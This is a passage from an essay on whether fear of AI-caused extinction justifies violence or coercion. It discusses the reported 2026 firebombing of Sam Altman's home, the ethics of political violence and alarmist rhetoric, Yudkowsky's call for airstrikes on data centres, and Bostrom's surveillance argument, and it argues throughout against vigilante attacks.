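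Some people who fear AI have also gone beyond petitions. Members of the protest group Stop AI have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest. In 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic. Coxon resigned from the company. So people who believe the forecast don't have to choose between signing letters and committing murder, as the challenge assumes.

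### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) gives the federal government's account of the firebombing. According to this account, a 20-year-old Texan named Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's property in San Francisco at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. At about 5 a.m., he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters and hit the glass doors with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter.

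They also found a three-part document, which Villalobos says he apparently wrote. In the first part, headed "Your Last Warning", the writer says he killed or tried to kill Altman, gives the names and addresses of other people connected with AI companies, and says that if he is going to advocate killing, he must "lead by example". The second is about "our impending extinction", and the third is a letter to Altman in case he survived. The passages Villalobos quotes don't mention distant generations or the settlement of space.

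Local prosecutors brought eight charges over the attack on the home, including two of attempted murder, and three over the events at the headquarters. The SF District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) alleges that he intended to kill Altman and anyone else in the house. He pleaded not guilty on 5 May to the state charges, which carry between 19 years and life in prison, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). He also faces federal charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs.

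The defence and prosecution disagree about the defendant's state of mind. His lawyer said that he had been publicly advocating peaceful measures against the danger of AI and that he acted because of a mental health crisis. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said there was no evidence of mental illness and that he had understood "what he believed his mission to be", according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. At a bail hearing later in May, the judge accepted that he might be seriously ill but kept him in custody to protect the public.

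ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) covers the hearing on 8 July. The court heard that the accused man had a diagnosis that could make him eligible for treatment instead of prosecution. His lawyer was not seeking this at the time, but she said he had acute psychosis during the attack. The judge set 19 August for the preliminary hearing, where prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial. Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reports that police had also been looking for a possible accomplice, a young woman who phoned his hotel to request a late checkout.

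His known link to organised campaigning is slight. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt development of the most advanced AI, said he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. He held no formal role in the group, and none of the messages explicitly called for violence, Mowshowitz reports. Shapira, a PauseAI member, recalls less exactly that some of the messages hinted at the sender taking matters into his own hands, and that other members objected. Nobody knows how far the group's rhetoric influenced him and how far he joined because of fears he already had, as Mowshowitz points out.

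Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two people over a gunshot near Altman's home. Police booked them for negligent discharge of a firearm and did not establish that Altman was the target, though Dossier describes the incident as a second attack on him. OpenAI told Fox News that the incident was unrelated and that there was no sign anyone had targeted the house.

Other threats followed, and not all came from people worried about extinction. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes a man who allegedly threatened to skin the children of Anthropic employees as punishment for a supposed theft. Someone who feels robbed by an AI company may be as dangerous as someone who fears the company will cause human extinction.

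### Useless, or wrong even if it worked?

After the firebombing, PauseAI said that "violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for". Stop AI denied any involvement and said it seeks to protect human life. Dossier accepts that these statements seem sincere but argues that they don't solve the logical problem, because a consistent utilitarian who expects extinction might eventually conclude that violence was necessary.

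That is true of a strict utilitarian who objects to violence only because it doesn't work. She would drop her objection if she came to believe that a particular attack would work. But Dossier wrongly assumes that most people who fear AI reason like this. They may think that eight billion deaths would be terrible and still believe in rights, or in a duty not to take the law into their own hands.

Mowshowitz writes that political violence is ineffective, and that "it would be immoral even if it were effective". He adds that people who fear AI often stress that violence doesn't work because nearly everyone already accepts that it's wrong. It would be unfair to assume that someone who says arson will backfire would support it if it worked.

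He also says that the rule has no exceptions, which is harder to defend as a general principle. Many people admire Claus von Stauffenberg, the German officer who tried to kill Hitler with a bomb in July 1944. But Stauffenberg lived under a dictator who was already murdering millions and whom nobody could lawfully remove, and he had fellow conspirators ready to take over the government. Someone who attacks an AI executive in a democracy because of a disputed forecast has none of these reasons. Stauffenberg's exception doesn't justify such an attack, but the attacker may believe that his own case is similar. That is a good reason to teach the rule without exceptions, much as Yudkowsky recommends firm rules for people prone to rationalise.

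### Can a warning be too frightening?

In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) argues that people who expect the end of the world tolerate more risk and become more willing to support or commit extreme acts. The suspect in the April attack had earlier told a podcast that AI would probably lead to the end of the human race. Abrams also cites Ted Kaczynski, who sent bombs for nearly twenty years to stop what he saw as a technological disaster, and the Islamic State, which used prophecies of the last days to recruit fighters.

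These cases show that violent people sometimes use apocalyptic ideas, but they don't show how often those ideas make people violent. Abrams mentions a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans said that we are living in the end times. That is roughly 100 million adults, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone because of that belief. Even if apocalyptic belief doubled a person's chance of becoming violent, the chance would remain tiny. A small increase could still matter, because one person can carry out a bombing alone.

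Abrams also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat and embraced violence. But the dead include a landlord, a Border Patrol agent and two of the group's own associates, so the violence doesn't seem to have been a campaign against AI companies.

AI executives have given some of the most frightening warnings. Altman told the Senate that his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. After the firebombing, he wrote that fear and anxiety about AI are justified, but also suggested that a critical New Yorker profile may have contributed to the attack, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026). If journalists had to withhold criticism whenever a disturbed reader might act on it, they could hardly write about powerful people.

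We also can't ask people to keep quiet about a danger they sincerely believe in. An engineer who thinks a dam may burst should tell the people below it, even if one of them might threaten the owner, because silence would protect the owner by leaving everyone else in danger. Abrams accepts that AI leaders must be open about the risks and asks only for facts rather than fear, but a factual warning can be very frightening. If Hubinger really thinks there is a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade, he can't make that sound reassuring without misleading people.

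The engineer can still choose her words carefully. If she thinks the dam has a 10 percent chance of bursting, she shouldn't say that everyone is going to drown. She doesn't need to call the owner a mass murderer or publish his address. Mowshowitz asks people who fear AI to drop words such as "murderer" and "evil", and to stop saying that the companies brought violence on themselves, even if they think these things are true. He also mentions the writer Andy Masley, who urges caution in describing particular people and compares this to how people talk about abortion. Before Tiller's murder, the television host Bill O'Reilly repeatedly called him "Tiller the baby killer" on air. We can't know whether the nickname affected Roeder, but opponents of abortion could have made their whole case without it.

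### Air strikes on data centres

Mowshowitz exempts the force a state uses to enforce the law, which matters because the people who want to stop AI mostly want governments to do it. Critics who accuse them of preaching violence often cite Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in Time, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*. He called for a worldwide ban on training very large AI systems, with governments tracking the chips needed for it. If a country outside the agreement assembled a large cluster of chips, he wrote, other countries should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought they should even accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent the training.

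Shapira recalls that the investor Marc Andreessen treated the word "airstrikes" as proof that the movement was violent. Shapira replies that Yudkowsky was describing how to enforce a treaty, and that any serious treaty needs some penalty for breaking it. Yudkowsky later clarified that he was not proposing a nuclear first strike and that he opposes violence by individuals. He said he had mentioned airstrikes because he thought it more honest to acknowledge that laws ultimately depend on force.

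It is therefore wrong to read the article as an invitation to throw firebombs. But Shapira's defence leaves out the hardest part of the proposal, using force against countries that never joined the agreement. Those countries can't break a treaty they haven't signed. The United Nations Charter generally allows one state to use force against another only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, so an agreement among other governments to bomb them would not make the bombing lawful.

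In 1981 Israel bombed and destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later argued that the bombing drove Saddam Hussein to begin a secret nuclear weapons programme with far more resources. An attack on a data centre could likewise push a government to build the next one underground.

The size of the future makes a large difference to how much danger a government should accept. Suppose that an air strike has a 1 percent chance of starting a war that kills a billion people, after which the survivors recover. The expected cost is ten million lives. Counting only people alive today, the strike is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than

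10⁷ / (8.2 × 10⁹) = 0.0012,

or about an eighth of a percentage point. Counting 10¹⁶ future lives, a reduction of one in a billion is enough. A government that reasoned in the second way would be willing to risk war over data centres that almost certainly pose no danger. Yudkowsky doesn't need such reasoning, because he thinks that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone if anyone built it soon. His argument for the strikes depends on that forecast, and few governments would bomb another country on the strength of a forecast that so many experts reject.

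Satellites may be able to find a large data centre, but they can't show that the system inside would kill anyone. Governments would need evidence of both the data centre and the danger. The false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2002 are a warning about leaving the judgement to intelligence agencies that work in secret for leaders who may already want to attack.

### What the law adds

An elected legislature could instead pass a domestic ban. If a company breaks it, inspectors collect evidence, a judge hears both sides, and police may eventually break down the door and switch off the machines. The police are using force, but the company knew the rule in advance, could have avoided the raid by obeying it, and can appeal. Altman had none of these protections from whoever attacked his home, because the attacker alone made the rule, judged him and enforced it.

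Legal authority makes mistakes less likely and easier to correct, but it doesn't make every act right. Häggström's hypothetical president has legal authority over his nuclear weapons, but he would still commit an atrocity if he used them on Germany. So the law has to limit what officials may do as well as which officials may do it. Closing a data centre is a much smaller harm than killing the people who work there, and a government can reopen it if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

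### Watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if a single person could easily cause mass destruction. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it, unless that civilisation has unusually strong protections. For example, if anyone could make a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass, some of the world's billions of people would do it.

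Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, we will at some point invent something that by default devastates civilization. His argument doesn't depend on distant descendants, because he counts the death of 15 percent of the world's population as devastation, which would now mean about 1.2 billion people. He suggests that to prevent this, governments might need much stronger global institutions and the ability to watch nearly everyone closely enough to stop an attack before it happened. He imagines a "freedom tag" that everyone would have to wear, with cameras and microphones connected to AI systems and human monitors.

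Bostrom concludes only that the danger of a black ball is one reason to develop these powers, and that the reason is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is. Critics sometimes read him as proposing such a system, but he deliberately gives the device a sinister name and warns that a despot could take the system over. Still, even a conditional argument for total surveillance could be useful to a government that wants it anyway.

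The system would also make many mistakes. Suppose one person in ten million would use the weapon, which comes to 820 people worldwide. If the monitors identified all of them but also flagged one innocent person in 10,000, they would flag about 820,000 innocent people, a thousand for every real attacker. Officials who believed that each suspect might kill a billion people would have a strong motive to lock up everyone flagged.

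Training the most advanced AI currently takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, so governments can regulate it by inspecting a few companies and recording who buys the chips, without watching people at home. If someone learned to build equally dangerous systems on ordinary computers, Bostrom's argument would apply to AI much more strongly. A person who fears that outcome has a reason to support modest controls early, before anyone can argue that only extreme ones will work.

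The duration of emergency powers matters as well. Suppose that living under close surveillance makes a year of life worth 5 percent less, and that people have 40 years left on average. A permanent system costs them 5 percent of the value of their remaining lives, so on this simple count it has to reduce the risk of everyone's death by more than five percentage points to be worthwhile. A system that ends after five years costs only

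5% × 5/40 = 0.6%,

so a reduction of 0.6 points is enough.

This assumes that the powers end. American presidents have kept renewing the national emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. A government could say that the danger from AI will last as long as anyone knows how to build it, which may be for ever. A legislature can reduce this risk by setting an expiry date and requiring the government to publish its evidence before each vote to renew. Limiting the powers to chips and data centres would also be wise, because a government that watched everyone could identify its opponents before they could vote it out.
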